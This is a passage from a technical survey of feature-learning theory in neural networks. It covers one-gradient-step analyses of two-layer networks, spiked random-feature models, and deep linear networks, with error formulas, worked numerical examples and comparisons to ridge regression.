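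Some of this correlation is automatic, because G = WᵀKW, where K is the corresponding average for gradients with respect to Wx, the layer's output before the nonlinearity. If K were the identity matrix, G would equal WᵀW. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.

They did this for a network trained to recognise whether people in photographs wear glasses. In the first layer, the correlation between the diagonals of WᵀW and G was 0.91 with the real K and 0.04 with the random one. The alignment thus depends on coordination between the layer's weights and the way the rest of the network uses its output, and independent random layers lack this coordination.

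The other test used 32 independent Gaussian inputs and a target made of products of the first five. The correlation was 0.93 and fell only to 0.53 in the control. The two drops are not directly comparable, because this test used the cosine similarity of the full matrices without subtracting their means. This measure can't be negative for matrices of this type, so even unrelated ones tend to score well above zero.

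The true target is known in the synthetic test, and both WᵀW and G were concentrated on its five relevant inputs, as a spike model assumes. With real photographs, a high correlation between WᵀW and G shows only that the weights agree with the function the network has learned, which may be wrong.

The correlation also depends on how much training changes the weights. In the synthetic task, when the initial weights were large, WᵀW stayed close to the identity matrix and the alignment did not develop. Beaglehole and colleagues then changed the optimiser to move the first layer at a fixed, high speed and the other layers slowly. The correlation came close to 1 at every initial scale, and the weights matched the true target better. They also give a mathematical argument that gradient descent tends to produce this alignment early in training.

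### Alignment as an assumption

The models with structured random weights do not train the first layer. One can object that they assume what a theory of feature learning ought to explain, since weights biased towards the target will naturally give a lower error. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan themselves say that random-feature models can't capture how learned representations affect generalisation in richly trained networks.

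The one-spike example shows how much this assumption can contribute. With s² = 99 and 200 samples, the test error was 0.17. Without advance knowledge of e, no method can achieve an average test error below 0.8 over all possible directions with the same number of samples, because 200 noiseless samples determine only a fifth of the squared length of e. The rest of the improvement comes from information about e that was built into the weights.

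These models are useful because they separate the benefit of knowing the direction from the difficulty of finding it. Training mixes the two, so a network that fails to improve may have found the wrong direction or gained little from the right one. With imposed alignment, one can calculate the benefit for any η and s² and then ask how hard it would be to reach those values.

For the linear target, the least-squares estimate of e from n₀ noiseless samples has η² = n₀/M, so reaching η² = 0.9 takes 900 samples when M = 1000. A hundred features with s² = 99 along this estimate would have an error floor of 0.16. Ordinary regression on z with the same 900 samples gives a test error of 0.10, so learning features this way has no advantage for a single linear task.

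Aligning the projections with the target direction e can be worthwhile if later tasks depend on the same direction, because e is then already known and a few hundred samples are enough to fit the readout. It can also help within a single task if the target is nonlinear. With M = 1,000, a general quadratic function of z has about 500,000 coefficients to fit, but a quadratic function of e·z has only three once e is known.

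Imposed alignment is also an idealisation because the chosen weights are independent of the training samples. The exact formulas for the readout rely on this independence. When a network trains both layers on the same data, the benefit calculated from a given η and s² is probably too optimistic, for the reason given earlier for reused samples.

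## One gradient step in a two-layer network

Weights biased towards the target lower the test error, but so far this bias has been an assumption. A single step of gradient descent on the first layer is enough to create it. The step moves every neuron's weights along nearly the same direction, so the updated weights stay simple enough for exact calculations. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues derived these results in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, and later papers extend them to other step sizes.

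### The first gradient

Let the inputs z be M independent standard Gaussian variables, and let the target depend on a single direction,

y = g(e·z) + ε,

where e is a unit vector, g is a fixed function with mean zero, and ε is label noise of variance σ². The network computes

f(z) = (1/√p) Σ_j a_j φ(w_j·z).

At the start, the entries of the w_j are independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/M, and the a_j are independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/p, so the output is close to zero. Now hold the a_j fixed and take one gradient step on the squared error over n₀ samples. With step size τ, in units that absorb the factor 1/√p, the weights become

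w_j + τ(a_j/n₀) Σ_i (y_i − f(z_i)) φ′(w_j·z_i) z_i.

Two simplifications make the structure visible. The initial output f(z_i) is negligible next to y_i. The slope φ′(w_j·z_i) equals its average plus a fluctuation, and for Gaussian inputs the average is μ₁, the linear coefficient from Gaussian equivalence. The fluctuations differ from neuron to neuron and do not add up to a common direction. What remains is

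w_j + τμ₁a_j b̂, with b̂ = (1/n₀) Σ_i y_i z_i.

Every neuron moves approximately along the same vector b̂, by an amount proportional to its own a_j, so the change in the weight matrix is approximately rank one. Ba and colleagues proved that the relative error of this rank-one approximation is at most of order log²n₀/√n₀ in the operator norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They assume that μ₁ is not zero and that φ has bounded first, second and third derivatives.

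The average of b̂ is g₁e, where g₁ = E[t·g(t)] for a standard Gaussian t is the strength of the target's linear part. The nonlinear part of the target contributes only noise to b̂. If η is again the cosine of the angle between the spike and e, then

η² = g₁² / (g₁² + (M/n₀)(E[g²] + σ²)).

For a noiseless target with g = erf, η² is 0.48 at n₀ = M, 0.79 at n₀ = 4M and 0.90 at n₀ = 10M. If the target has no linear part, η is zero for every ratio n₀/M.

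Since the a_j are independent Gaussian numbers, the updated weights are the one-spike random weights of the previous section, with a spike of strength

s² = τ²μ₁²|b̂|²M/p

along b̂. Take that section's example of a linear target with M = 1,000 and p = 100, and let φ be linear too. A step with τ = 1 on 1,000 noiseless samples gives η² = 0.5 and s² = 20. The share of the target variance that a readout can capture rises from 10% to 40%. As before, ordinary regression on z does better for a linear target, so the interesting case is a nonlinear one.

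The spike does not always show up in the singular values of the weight matrix. Ba and colleagues proved that one singular value separates from the rest when

τμ₁|b̂| > (p/M)^(1/4).

When erf is both the activation and the target, with n₀ = 4M and p = 2M, this requires τ > 2.5. The squared overlap between the leading singular vector and e is 0.28 at τ = 3 and 0.63 at τ = 5, and it approaches η² = 0.79 as τ grows.

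### Fresh samples for the readout

After the step, Ba and colleagues use ridge regression on n fresh samples to fit a new readout to the features x_j = φ(w_j·z). They compare the procedure to pretraining a representation on one dataset and using it on another. Reusing the old samples would invalidate the formulas for fixed features, as explained earlier.

Because of the split, the first layer is trained on n samples and the readout on another n, while the random-feature model gets only the n samples for the readout. Some of the measured gain over random features may therefore come from the extra data. This doesn't explain the results for large steps, because random features can't match those results with any number of samples proportional to M.

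### A small step

Suppose first that τ stays constant as n, p and M grow together. The step then changes the weight matrix by an amount comparable in operator norm to the matrix itself. Each neuron's input w_j·z changes by only about 1/√p, but this matters because all p neurons move together.

The neurons stay nearly perpendicular to one another, and Gaussian equivalence still holds. The test error is the same as for the features μ₁w_j·z + μ⋆u_j, computed with the updated weights. Ba and colleagues proved this for odd φ, a positive ridge and a readout fitted on fresh samples. Their published theorem covers one step, while an earlier version of the paper states the result for any fixed number of steps. In a simulation of 50 steps with τ = 0.2, the predictions matched the early phase of training, but the equivalence can fail with longer training.

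These equivalent features contain z only linearly, so no readout can fit the nonlinear part of the target. The test error can't fall below

E[g²] − g₁²,

which is the error of the best linear function of the inputs. This is 8.6% of the target variance for g = erf and 14.9% for a sine. The same bound applies to the untrained features, and to kernels that depend only on distances or inner products between inputs.

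Above this bound, the step lowers the limiting test error whenever τ, μ₁ and g₁ are all nonzero, for any ratios n/M and p/M. Ba and colleagues showed this by deriving an exact formula for the limiting drop in error. The error therefore falls even when the spike is too weak to separate from the other singular values. With many samples per input dimension, the gain increases with τ. It disappears when p is much larger than M, perhaps because the random features already do well there. Simulations with M = 512, averaged over 50 runs, agreed with the formula.

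### A large step

Now let τ grow in proportion to √p. Each individual weight then changes by about as much as its initial size. This scaling matches the maximal update parametrisation, a way of setting up very wide networks so that they still learn features. The features become

x_j = φ(w_j·z + r_jκ), with κ = b̂·z/|b̂| and r_j = τμ₁a_j|b̂|,

where w_j is the initial weight vector, κ is the input's component along the learned direction, and r_j no longer shrinks as the network grows. (The fluctuations of φ′ also matter at this step size, but they mainly add to the random part of the weights.)

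Averaging over many neurons with the same r removes most of the dependence on the random weights and leaves

h_r(κ) = E[φ(t + rκ)],

where t is a standard Gaussian variable. This is a nonlinear function of κ. For φ = erf it equals erf(rκ/√3), so neurons with r = √3 can together reproduce the target erf(κ) exactly. Because the a_j vary, some neurons have r close to √3 whatever the exact step size.

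Ba and colleagues turned this argument into a bound on the test error. Let D be the smallest possible value of E[(g(t) − h_r(t))²] over all r. If φ is bounded, n/M is large enough and the ridge lies in a suitable range, the test error is at most

10D + C(√(D·M/n) + M/n)

for some constant C. When φ and g are both erf, D is zero and the error falls as M/n, which eventually takes it below the bound for linear functions. They prove that a network with φ = g = tanh also beats the linear bound once n/M is large enough.

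The target must therefore have a linear part, so that the gradient reveals the direction, and its shape must be close to one of the functions h_r. The factor of 10, which Ba and colleagues did not try to optimise, limits what we can prove with the bound. For an erf network and a sine target, D is about 0.009, so the bound is at least 0.09. The best linear function has an error of 0.064, so the theorem does not establish an advantage over linear functions here, although the more precise calculation below does.

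### One spike for each polynomial degree

Between these two scalings lie steps that grow as n^α with 0 < α < 1/2. At these sizes the shift r_jκ is small, and one can expand φ(w_j·z + r_jκ) in powers of it. The term of degree k adds a rank-one matrix to the n × p matrix of features, with entries proportional to

c_k r_j^k κ_i^k,

where c_k is the k-th Hermite coefficient of φ and κ_i is the value of κ for sample i.

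Since r_j is of order n^(α−1/2), this matrix has an operator norm of order n^(1+k(α−1/2)). The untrained features have norm √n. The k-th term therefore stands out once

α > (k − 1)/(2k),

which gives thresholds of 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 for the first four degrees.

*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that between consecutive thresholds, the feature matrix is the untrained one plus ℓ spikes, where ℓ is the number of thresholds passed. The leading singular vectors span the powers κ, κ², …, κ^ℓ. Keeping only the untrained matrix and the spikes does not change the limiting training and test errors. Ordinary Gaussian equivalence fails for the trained features but still applies to the untrained part, so the errors have exact formulas.

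With two spikes, the test error falls by

η²g₁²Γ₁ + η⁴g₂²Γ₂,

where g₂ is the coefficient of the quadratic t² − 1 in the target, and Γ₁ and Γ₂ do not depend on the target. The fourth power of η appears because a quadratic function of κ is less correlated with the same function of e·z than κ is with e·z. At η² = 0.5, misalignment halves the linear term and divides the quadratic one by four. If g₁ is zero, then η is zero as well, and the step gains nothing however large g₂ is.

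In the limit, the error as a function of α is constant between thresholds and jumps at each one. Moniri and colleagues tested this with n = 1,000, p = 500, M = 300 and a shifted ReLU. They used two targets with the same linear part, one with label noise of variance 1 and the other with a quadratic term of variance 1. Both errors fell as τ increased towards n^(1/4), then separated between n^(1/4) and n^(1/3), where the network begins to fit the quadratic term.

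At this sample size, n^(1/4) is 5.6 and n^(1/3) is 10, so one stair covers less than a factor of two in step size. The simulation supports the order in which the network learns the terms, but it would need far more samples to show a sharp staircase. Moniri and colleagues note that convergence to the limit can be slow.

### The spiked random-feature model

As α approaches 1/2 the number of spikes goes to infinity, and the expansion breaks down. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, avoid it by treating κ exactly. They model the trained network by spiked random features,

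x_j = φ(w_j·z + rκ),

where the w_j are random vectors of squared length c, independent of the data, and κ is the component of z along a direction with cosine η to e. Every neuron has the same r because they start with all a_j equal to 1/√p.

To match this model to a network after a step on n₀ noiseless samples, they use the formula for η given earlier together with

r = (τ/√p)μ₁|b̂| and c = 1 + (τ/√p)²v(M/n₀)E[g²],

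where v is the variance of φ′(t). The extra variance in c comes from the fluctuations of φ′, which are negligible for a small step but not for this one.

For a fixed κ, the term rκ is just an offset, and the features are ordinary random features with a shifted activation. Gaussian equivalence then applies separately for each κ:

x_j ≈ μ₀(κ) + μ₁(κ)w_j·z + μ₂(κ)u_j.

The u_j are independent Gaussian noise, and the coefficients are

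μ₀(κ) = E[φ(t + rκ)], μ₁(κ) = E[tφ(t + rκ)]/c, and μ₂(κ)² = E[φ(t + rκ)²] − cμ₁(κ)² − μ₀(κ)²,

with t now a Gaussian variable of variance c. This is conditional Gaussian equivalence. Taken over all samples, the features are not Gaussian, because their mean and covariance depend on κ. A readout can fit certain nonlinear functions of κ, but only linear functions of the input's other components.

The model also bounds the lowest test error that one step can achieve. Suppose that n₀ is so large that η = 1, and that the ridge is tuned. The test error is then at most the error of the best fit to g(κ) by a multiple of μ₀(κ), and at least the error of the best fit by a combination of μ₀(κ) and κμ₁(κ). The table gives these bounds for an erf network with the best step size, as percentages of the target variance.

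| Target g(t) | Best linear function of z | One large step |
|---|---|---|
| erf(t) | 8.6% | 0% |
| sin(t) | 14.9% | at most 1.9% |
| t + (t² − 1)/√2 | 50% | 50% |
| t² − 1 | 100% | 100% |

The third target gains nothing because it is quadratic, and therefore even, while erf is odd, which makes μ₀(κ) and κμ₁(κ) odd too. An activation with a quadratic part, such as the shifted ReLU of Moniri and colleagues, can learn this target. No activation helps with the last target, because b̂ contains no information about e.

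These results are less rigorous than the earlier ones. Cui and colleagues adapt conditional Gaussian equivalence from a theorem in earlier work, but they derive the test error with the replica method. They also treat the random part of the updated weights as having no preferred direction, which they describe as an approximation.

Simulations tested the result on actual two-layer networks rather than the spiked model. With M = 2,000 and a tanh activation, test errors averaged over five runs closely followed the theory for both tanh and sine targets and for different values of n₀. For the sine target, the test error stayed well above the linear bound of 0.064 with untrained features but fell below it when the first layer was trained.

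Another simulation used p = M = 2,000, a tanh target and a readout fitted to 4,000 samples. Without a gradient step, the network's average output as a function of e·z was a straight line. After a step on 5,000 samples, it closely followed the tanh curve. By the formulas above, this step has η² = 0.70 and r = 1.1, so the direction need not be very accurate for the network to learn the curvature.

### The spectrum of the learned features

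Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, replaced much of this with proofs. They assume that n₀ grows at least as fast as M^(1+δ) for some δ > 0. The updated weights are then the initial weights plus a spike along e itself, up to an error whose operator norm vanishes. In this regime, they also prove the test-error formula that Cui and colleagues had derived with the replica method.

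If n₀ is only proportional to M, the random part of the weights has preferred directions, contrary to the approximation. Cui and colleagues used sample sizes of this kind in their simulations, so the close agreement they saw is an empirical finding that the proof does not cover.

The proof uses the inverse matrix (XᵀX/p − ζI)⁻¹, where ζ is a complex number. The way this matrix varies with ζ determines the eigenvalues of XᵀX/p. Dandi and colleagues average first over the data and then over the initial weights, treating κ separately because the features depend on it much more strongly than on any other component of the input. This leaves a few self-consistent equations, whose solution gives the spectrum and the test error.

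Smaller steps only add spikes to the spectrum and leave its bulk unchanged. A step proportional to √p changes the bulk itself. In an example with a ReLU network and a sine target, the eigenvalues spread over a wider range and had a longer upper tail than before training, as the theory predicted. μ₀(κ) also produces a few eigenvalues of order M far outside the bulk.

Dandi and colleagues interpret the new shape as the spikes described by Moniri and colleagues growing in number and merging with the bulk as α approaches 1/2. Conditional Gaussian equivalence suggests a complementary explanation. Because μ₁(κ) and μ₂(κ) differ between samples, some samples have more variable features than others, and mixing them stretches the spectrum. Earlier experiments found that heavier tails in trained networks tend to go with better generalisation. In this model, one gradient step produces both a heavier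 tail and better generalisation, but this does not mean that a longer tail lowers the test error by itself.

The initial readout also limits what the network can learn. If all the a_j are equal, the features provide only two functions of κ, μ₀(κ) and κμ₁(κ). If the a_j take k different values, each value gives its own r and pair of functions, so there are generally 2k functions. For an erf network, μ₀(κ) is monotonic when k = 1, but a combination of two such functions can rise over some values of κ and fall over others.

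Dandi and colleagues compared k = 1, 2 and 4 in a ReLU network with p = 2,048, a tanh target and λ = 0.01. The test error was clearly lower for k = 2 and k = 4 than for k = 1, and averages over five runs agreed with the theory. Their theorem requires an odd activation, which ReLU is not, so this agreement suggests that the result holds more widely. The proof does not extend to Gaussian a_j, which take infinitely many values.

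### Targets that need more than one step

A single step finds only one direction. If the target is a sum of functions g_k(e_k·z) along several perpendicular directions, b̂ estimates the sum of the e_k, each weighted by the strength of the linear part of g_k. For two equally strong terms, the network learns the direction halfway between e₁ and e₂. It can then fit nonlinear functions along that direction, but not g₁ and g₂ separately. If g_k has no linear part, e_k does not contribute to b̂.

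A second step can remove both restrictions. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analysed two steps of sizes p^α₁ and p^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. The second step adds up to

α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down,

new directions to the weights, provided that φ has enough nonzero Hermite coefficients. If α₁ + α₂ < 1/2 this number is zero, and two steps on the same samples are equivalent to one longer step.

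The new directions have the form

(1/n) Σ_i y_i ŷ_i^k z_i, with ŷ_i = b̂·z_i,

where ŷ_i is the linear prediction of the label from the first step. If the second step uses fresh samples, these directions still miss every e_k without a linear part. If it reuses the same samples, ŷ_i contains a multiple of y_i itself, because sample i helped to determine b̂. The sum then includes higher powers of the label. For g(t) = t³ − 3t, the label is uncorrelated with e·z, but its cube is not, so the term with k = 2 points partly towards e.

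Moniri and Hassani confirmed this with n = 40,000, M = 14,000, p = 20,000 and exponents of 0.3 and 0.4. The second singular vector of the weights aligned with e when samples were reused, but no singular vector did when the samples were fresh. Reusing data can therefore help the first layer find a direction, even though it biases a readout fitted on the same samples. Their theorems describe the weights but do not give the test error.

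Isotropic inputs are another simplification, since they vary equally in all directions and so don't indicate which one matters. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step*, allow mixtures of Gaussian clusters whose covariances have a few spikes. They prove that a version of conditional Gaussian equivalence still holds if one also conditions on the cluster and the spiked directions. Below the largest scaling, the network also has the same errors as one with a polynomial activation plus noise. The polynomial's degree depends on the step size multiplied by the largest input variance.

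In simulations that held this product fixed, the test error was lower with a large input variance and a small step than with a small variance and a large step. A strong direction in the data can thus partly substitute for feature learning, as it did for untrained random features.

Demir and Doğan also distinguished T-shirts from trousers, and sandals from ankle boots, in artificial images from a generator trained on Fashion-MNIST. With 500 training samples, the polynomial network had nearly the same test error as the original. This is limited evidence about real images, because they removed the class means, rescaled the images and added noise to fit the assumptions. Removing the means discards information that normally helps tell the classes apart. For deep linear networks, *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies spiked inputs, varying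 both the strength of the spike and its alignment with the target.

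## One gradient step in a deep linear network

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them, so its output is a linear function of the input. Unlike the two-layer networks above, it can't gain from fitting curvature after a large gradient step. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin calculate that after one step every layer gains a feature aligned with the target, but the refitted predictor is the old one multiplied by a constant.

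### The model

The inputs z are Gaussian, with variance 1 + γ along a unit vector v and variance 1 in every other direction. The labels are y = e·z + ε, where e is a unit vector with e·v = ρ and the label noise ε has variance σ². γ and ρ correspond to s² and η in the earlier spiked models. The number of samples n is smaller than the input dimension M, so ψ = n/M < 1.

The network multiplies z by a series of random Gaussian matrices, with layers of width N. Scaling the output by 1/N makes it start near zero and lets the features change even when N is very large. Bhandarkar and Hanin take one gradient step of size τ on all the weights at once, then fit a ridge readout on the activations of layer ℓ using the same n samples.

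Ridge regression depends on the features only through their inner products. Let K be the n × n matrix with entries z_i·z_j/M, and k(z) the vector with entries z·z_i/M. Ridge regression on the raw inputs predicts

f(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where λ now stands for the whole amount added to the matrix, written nλ until now. Very wide random layers preserve inner products, so before training every layer has the kernel K. The random features therefore do exactly as well as the raw inputs, and ridge regression on the inputs is the baseline that the learned features have to beat.

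### The new kernel

As N goes to infinity, the step changes the kernel of layer ℓ from K to

K + cKyyᵀK, with c = τ²d_ℓ/n² and d_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

The added term is b̂·z, where b̂ = (1/n)Σ_i y_i z_i, which is what one extra feature would contribute. The neurons of a two-layer network move along the same vector b̂.

The factor d_ℓ comes from the gradient's changes to the ℓ weight matrices below layer ℓ, each of which shifts the layer's activations in proportion to b̂·z. If these shifts are numbered from the top down, the inner product of shifts i and j is proportional to min(i, j) in the wide limit, and d_ℓ is the sum of min(i, j) over all pairs. The shifts reinforce one another because the gradient changes every matrix to move the output in the same direction. The factor is 1 for the first layer and 385 for the tenth.

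Bhandarkar and Hanin checked this on ten-layer networks with 10 samples in 30 dimensions. As they increased the width to 5,000, the change in the kernel approached the predicted form at every layer.

### Why the predictor only changes by a factor

Write A = K + λI, u = Ky, α = uᵀA⁻¹y and β = uᵀA⁻¹u. A new input is compared with the training inputs through k(z) + c(k(z)·y)u, so the new predictor is

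f_new(z) = [k(z) + c(k(z)·y)u]ᵀ(A + cuuᵀ)⁻¹y.

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives

(A + cuuᵀ)⁻¹y = A⁻¹y − (cα/(1 + cβ))A⁻¹u.

Two facts finish the calculation. Since A⁻¹K = I − λA⁻¹, the vector A⁻¹u equals y − λA⁻¹y. And the product of uᵀ with the left-hand side is α/(1 + cβ). After substitution, the terms containing k(z)·y cancel, which leaves

f_new(z) = F·f(z), with F = 1 + λcα/(1 + cβ).

α and β are nonnegative, so F ≥ 1. If λ = 0, then F = 1, and the step does not affect the predictions, whatever its size or the layer's depth.

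The cancellation occurs only if the kernel and the readout use the same labels y. If the readout were fit on fresh samples, as in the two-layer results, b̂·z would be a new feature and the predictor would change direction.

A very large c makes the penalty on the learned feature negligible. F then approaches the value at which the training residuals are uncorrelated with b̂·z, so the training data limit the rescaling.

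As n and M grow, F converges to a fixed number that depends on the step only through its strength τ²d_ℓ/M. With M = 5,000, a strength of 10 requires a step size of 224 for the first layer but only 11 for the tenth. Depth has no other effect here, so a step on a deeper layer gives the same predictions as a larger step on the first layer.

### Less shrinkage, more noise

Ridge regression keeps a fraction ω/(ω + λ) of the fit along a sample direction with eigenvalue ω, and the new predictor keeps F times as much. For small λ and a strong step, its fit along this direction, relative to the fit without a ridge, is about

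1 + λ(1/ω̄ − 1/ω),

where ω̄ is the average eigenvalue, weighted by how much of the labels lies along each direction. Suppose ω̄ = 2 and λ = 0.1. A direction with ω = 4 ends up at about 1.03 and one with ω = 0.5 at about 0.85, while ridge alone would give 0.98 and 0.80. The strong direction recovers more than it lost, and the weak one stays suppressed.

This rescaling by F increases the predictor's variance, the scatter between training sets, by a factor of F². But it also moves the average prediction closer to the target, and Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that for small λ the bias is lower than with ridge alone.

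Whether the exchange pays off depends on two numbers from the general error formula, the covariance m between target and prediction and the variance q of the prediction. The rescaled predictor has test error

(target variance) − 2Fm + F²q,

so a factor slightly above 1 helps exactly when m > q.

### The signal-to-noise window

Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that learned features win if

(1 + γψ)² / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³].

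The ratio ρ²/σ² acts as a signal-to-noise ratio. Above the lower edge, the predictor without a ridge has m > q, so multiplying it by a factor slightly above 1 would reduce its error. Freeman (2025) studied this kind of inflation directly in *Shrinkage to Infinity* and found that it can help when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. In the deep linear network, the gradient step provides this factor, but only if there is a ridge.

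A small ridge reduces the baseline's error below the upper edge but increases it above that edge. Above the edge, the baseline may therefore have its lowest error at λ = 0, where the gradient step has no effect.

The theorem compares the lowest test error after a gradient step, over all positive ridge penalties and step strengths, with the lowest test error of ordinary ridge regression, over all λ ≥ 0. The ridge penalty is tuned on the true test error in both cases, but only the learned features also have a step strength to tune. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a step of any given strength will help.

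For n/M = 0.2 and γ = 10, the window runs from 0.13 to 0.48, so a ratio of 0.25 is inside it. For γ = 0.25, the window's lower edge is 5.5, so a ratio of 1 is well below it. The table gives test errors from the limiting formula for these two cases and for a strong spike nearly perpendicular to the target, all with σ² = 1.

| γ | ρ²/σ² | Window | Tuned ridge | Step of strength 10, tuned ridge | Strength also tuned |
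|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.48 | 1.076 | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 5.5 to 7.2 | 1.061 | 1.065 | 1.059 |
| 20 | 0.0049 | 0.09 to 0.58 | 0.911 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

At γ = 10, a step of strength 10 lowers the error by 14%. In the other two cases, the same step raises the error slightly. A much weaker step, of strength roughly 0.1 to 0.2, would still lower the error in those cases, though by at most 1%. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a step can also help outside the window.

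Bhandarkar and Hanin simulated these three cases with M = 5,000, n = 1,000 and a strength of 10, averaging over 100 datasets, and the results support the limiting formula. But they calculated F from each dataset instead of training a network, so the simulations test the limit of many samples and dimensions. Only the small ten-layer experiment tests the kernel of an actual network.

The gain at γ = 10 comes from combining the factor F with a much stronger ridge. The best ordinary ridge, with λ ≈ 0.12, keeps on average 70% of the target's coefficient along the spike and 17% of its coefficients elsewhere. After the step, the best λ is about 7 and F is about 3.5, which keeps 75% along the spike and 8% elsewhere. The stronger ridge shrinks the coefficients in directions about which 1,000 samples provide little information, and the factor offsets this shrinkage along the spike, the direction that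 matters most.

### Isotropic inputs and perpendicular targets

If γ = 0 or ρ = 0, no combination of ridge and step strength beats ordinary ridge regression with λ = σ², as Bhandarkar and Hanin also prove. With label noise, any other combination does strictly worse.

A Bayesian argument explains the result for isotropic inputs. Suppose e is equally likely to point in any direction. In high dimension, this is nearly the same as a Gaussian prior on its components, and ridge regression with λ = σ² gives the posterior mean of e, which minimizes the average squared error. Because rotating isotropic inputs does not change their distribution, the result also holds for each e separately. If the spike is perpendicular to the target, the limiting error is the same as with no spike.

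This argument fails when the spike is aligned. A randomly chosen e would overlap with v by only about 1/√M, so a fixed ρ is information that the ridge penalty does not use. The gradient step recovers some of it through b̂, which is partly aligned with v.

### Is rescaling feature learning?

The step counts as feature learning under the definition used so far, because training on the task has changed the feature map of every layer. Several other works use the term broadly. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (2024) treats rescaling the output as one way for a network to learn, alongside aligning its weights. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course that leads from Gaussian processes to feature learning, includes an approach in which the data kernel changes only by a constant.

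*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between kernel rescaling, which changes only the kernel's overall size, and kernel adaptation, which changes it in particular directions. The gradient step in the deep linear network is adaptation in this sense because it adds a single direction. However, the same review describes work on linear networks in which adaptation has the same effect on the mean output as rescaling. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar equivalence for two-layer linear networks trained to equilibrium.

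Multiplying the kernel K by a constant has the same effect as dividing the ridge λ by that constant, so it gives no benefit when λ is tuned. But multiplying the predictor by F can produce predictions that no choice of λ can. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) makes a related point in its survey of earlier theories, which is that layerwise rescaling changes how strongly each kernel direction is regularised but doesn't rotate the directions.

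A simple alternative is to fit ridge regression to the raw inputs and multiply the result by a constant chosen on a few held-out samples. With the best constant, this always does at least as well as the gradient step, which can only use the factors allowed by the formula for F. At γ = 10 and ρ²/σ² = 0.25, the best constant gives a test error of 0.80, compared with 0.92 for the best gradient step. The gradient step's advantage over tuned ridge regression therefore comes entirely from rescaling, and its scaling factor isn't especially good.

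An aligned kernel is therefore weak evidence that training has improved the predictions. *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks* (2023) gives an even clearer example. When the features can adapt without any structural constraint, the kernel gains a low-rank part aligned with the labels, but the predictions are exactly those of ridgeless regression with the initial kernel. The deep linear network behaves the same way at λ = 0. Testing whether the new features help more than a rescaling would require using them on fresh samples or on another task that depends on e.

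### When alignment with the spike does harm

A large overlap between target and spike helps the learned features compete with ridge regression, but it doesn't always make the problem easier. Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, study the same kind of data without a ridge or a gradient step. For n < M, their formula for the test error is, in the present notation,

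σ²ψ/(1 − ψ) + (1 − ψ)[1 + ρ²γ(C² − 2C − γ)/(C + γ)²], with C = M/n.

At γ = 10, ρ² = 0.25 and σ² = 1, this gives 1.094, the same value as Bhandarkar and Hanin's formula at λ = 0.

The error falls as ρ² increases only if the spike strength γ exceeds C(C − 2), which is 15 for n/M = 0.2. At γ = 10, moving the target from perpendicular to fully aligned raises the error from 1.05 to 1.23, while at γ = 20 it lowers the error from 1.05 to 0.92. So at γ = 10, alignment raises the error of the ridgeless fit, even though the gradient step's advantage comes from alignment. The two results are consistent because Li and Sonthalia keep the method fixed and change the target, whereas the window comes from comparing two methods on the same target.

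Mel and Pennington prove that, among targets of equal variance, a more strongly aligned target never has higher test error. Li and Sonthalia's result also seems to conflict with this theorem because they fix the length of e instead of the target's variance. Full alignment at γ = 10 therefore raises the variance from 1 to 11. As a share of the target's variance, the error falls from 105% to 11%.

Shrinkage causes the harm. Without a ridge, the fitted coefficient along the spike is on average a fraction (1 + γ)/(C + γ) of the true one, which is 73% at γ = 10 and C = 5. The missing 27% adds a large error because the inputs vary so much in this direction. If γ and C grow together, the fraction is only about half while the variance along the spike keeps rising, so the error of a fully aligned target grows without limit, roughly as C/4. Li and Sonthalia call this catastrophic overfitting. Doubling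 the predictor would prevent it, and the gradient step makes this kind of correction when there is a ridge. If γ grows faster than C², the fit recovers the coefficient without this correction and the error goes to zero.

The effect of alignment changes again if the labels weight the spike part of the input differently from the rest, so that they are no longer a linear function of z. At γ = 10 and C = 5, alignment then lowers the error only if the weight on the spike part is between 0.2 and 0.89 times the weight on the rest. Li and Sonthalia saw a similar pattern in three-layer ReLU networks, where alignment reduced the test error when the weight on the spike part was 1 but increased it when the weight was 0.1 or 10.

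## Networks with every layer fully trained

A network that has taken one gradient step still has mostly random weights. If training runs to the end, every layer depends on the same samples, so the formulas for fixed features no longer apply. Explicit solutions still exist for deep linear networks and for a one-hidden-layer linear network, and a good approximation exists for two-layer nonlinear networks.

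### Random and learned features in Bayesian linear networks

*Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression* (Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan, 2022) gives the most direct comparison between random-feature models and fully trained networks. The inputs z are isotropic Gaussian, and the labels are y = θ·z/√M + ε with |θ|² = M, so the target has variance 1. Every model predicts w·z/√M. In plain regression, w is a trainable vector. In the deep models, w is a product of L Gaussian matrices and a readout vector. The random-feature model draws the matrices once and trains only the readout, while the network trains both the matrices and the readout.

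Training here means Bayesian inference. The trainable weights have a Gaussian prior, scaled so that |w|² is vM on average, and the posterior contains only weights that fit the training labels as closely as possible. The test error is that of one random draw from this posterior, so it includes both the error of the average prediction and the scatter between draws.

Write ψ = n/M again and h = p/M for the relative width of a hidden layer. With fewer samples than input dimensions, plain regression has a test error of

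(1 − ψ) + σ²ψ/(1 − ψ) + v(1 − ψ).

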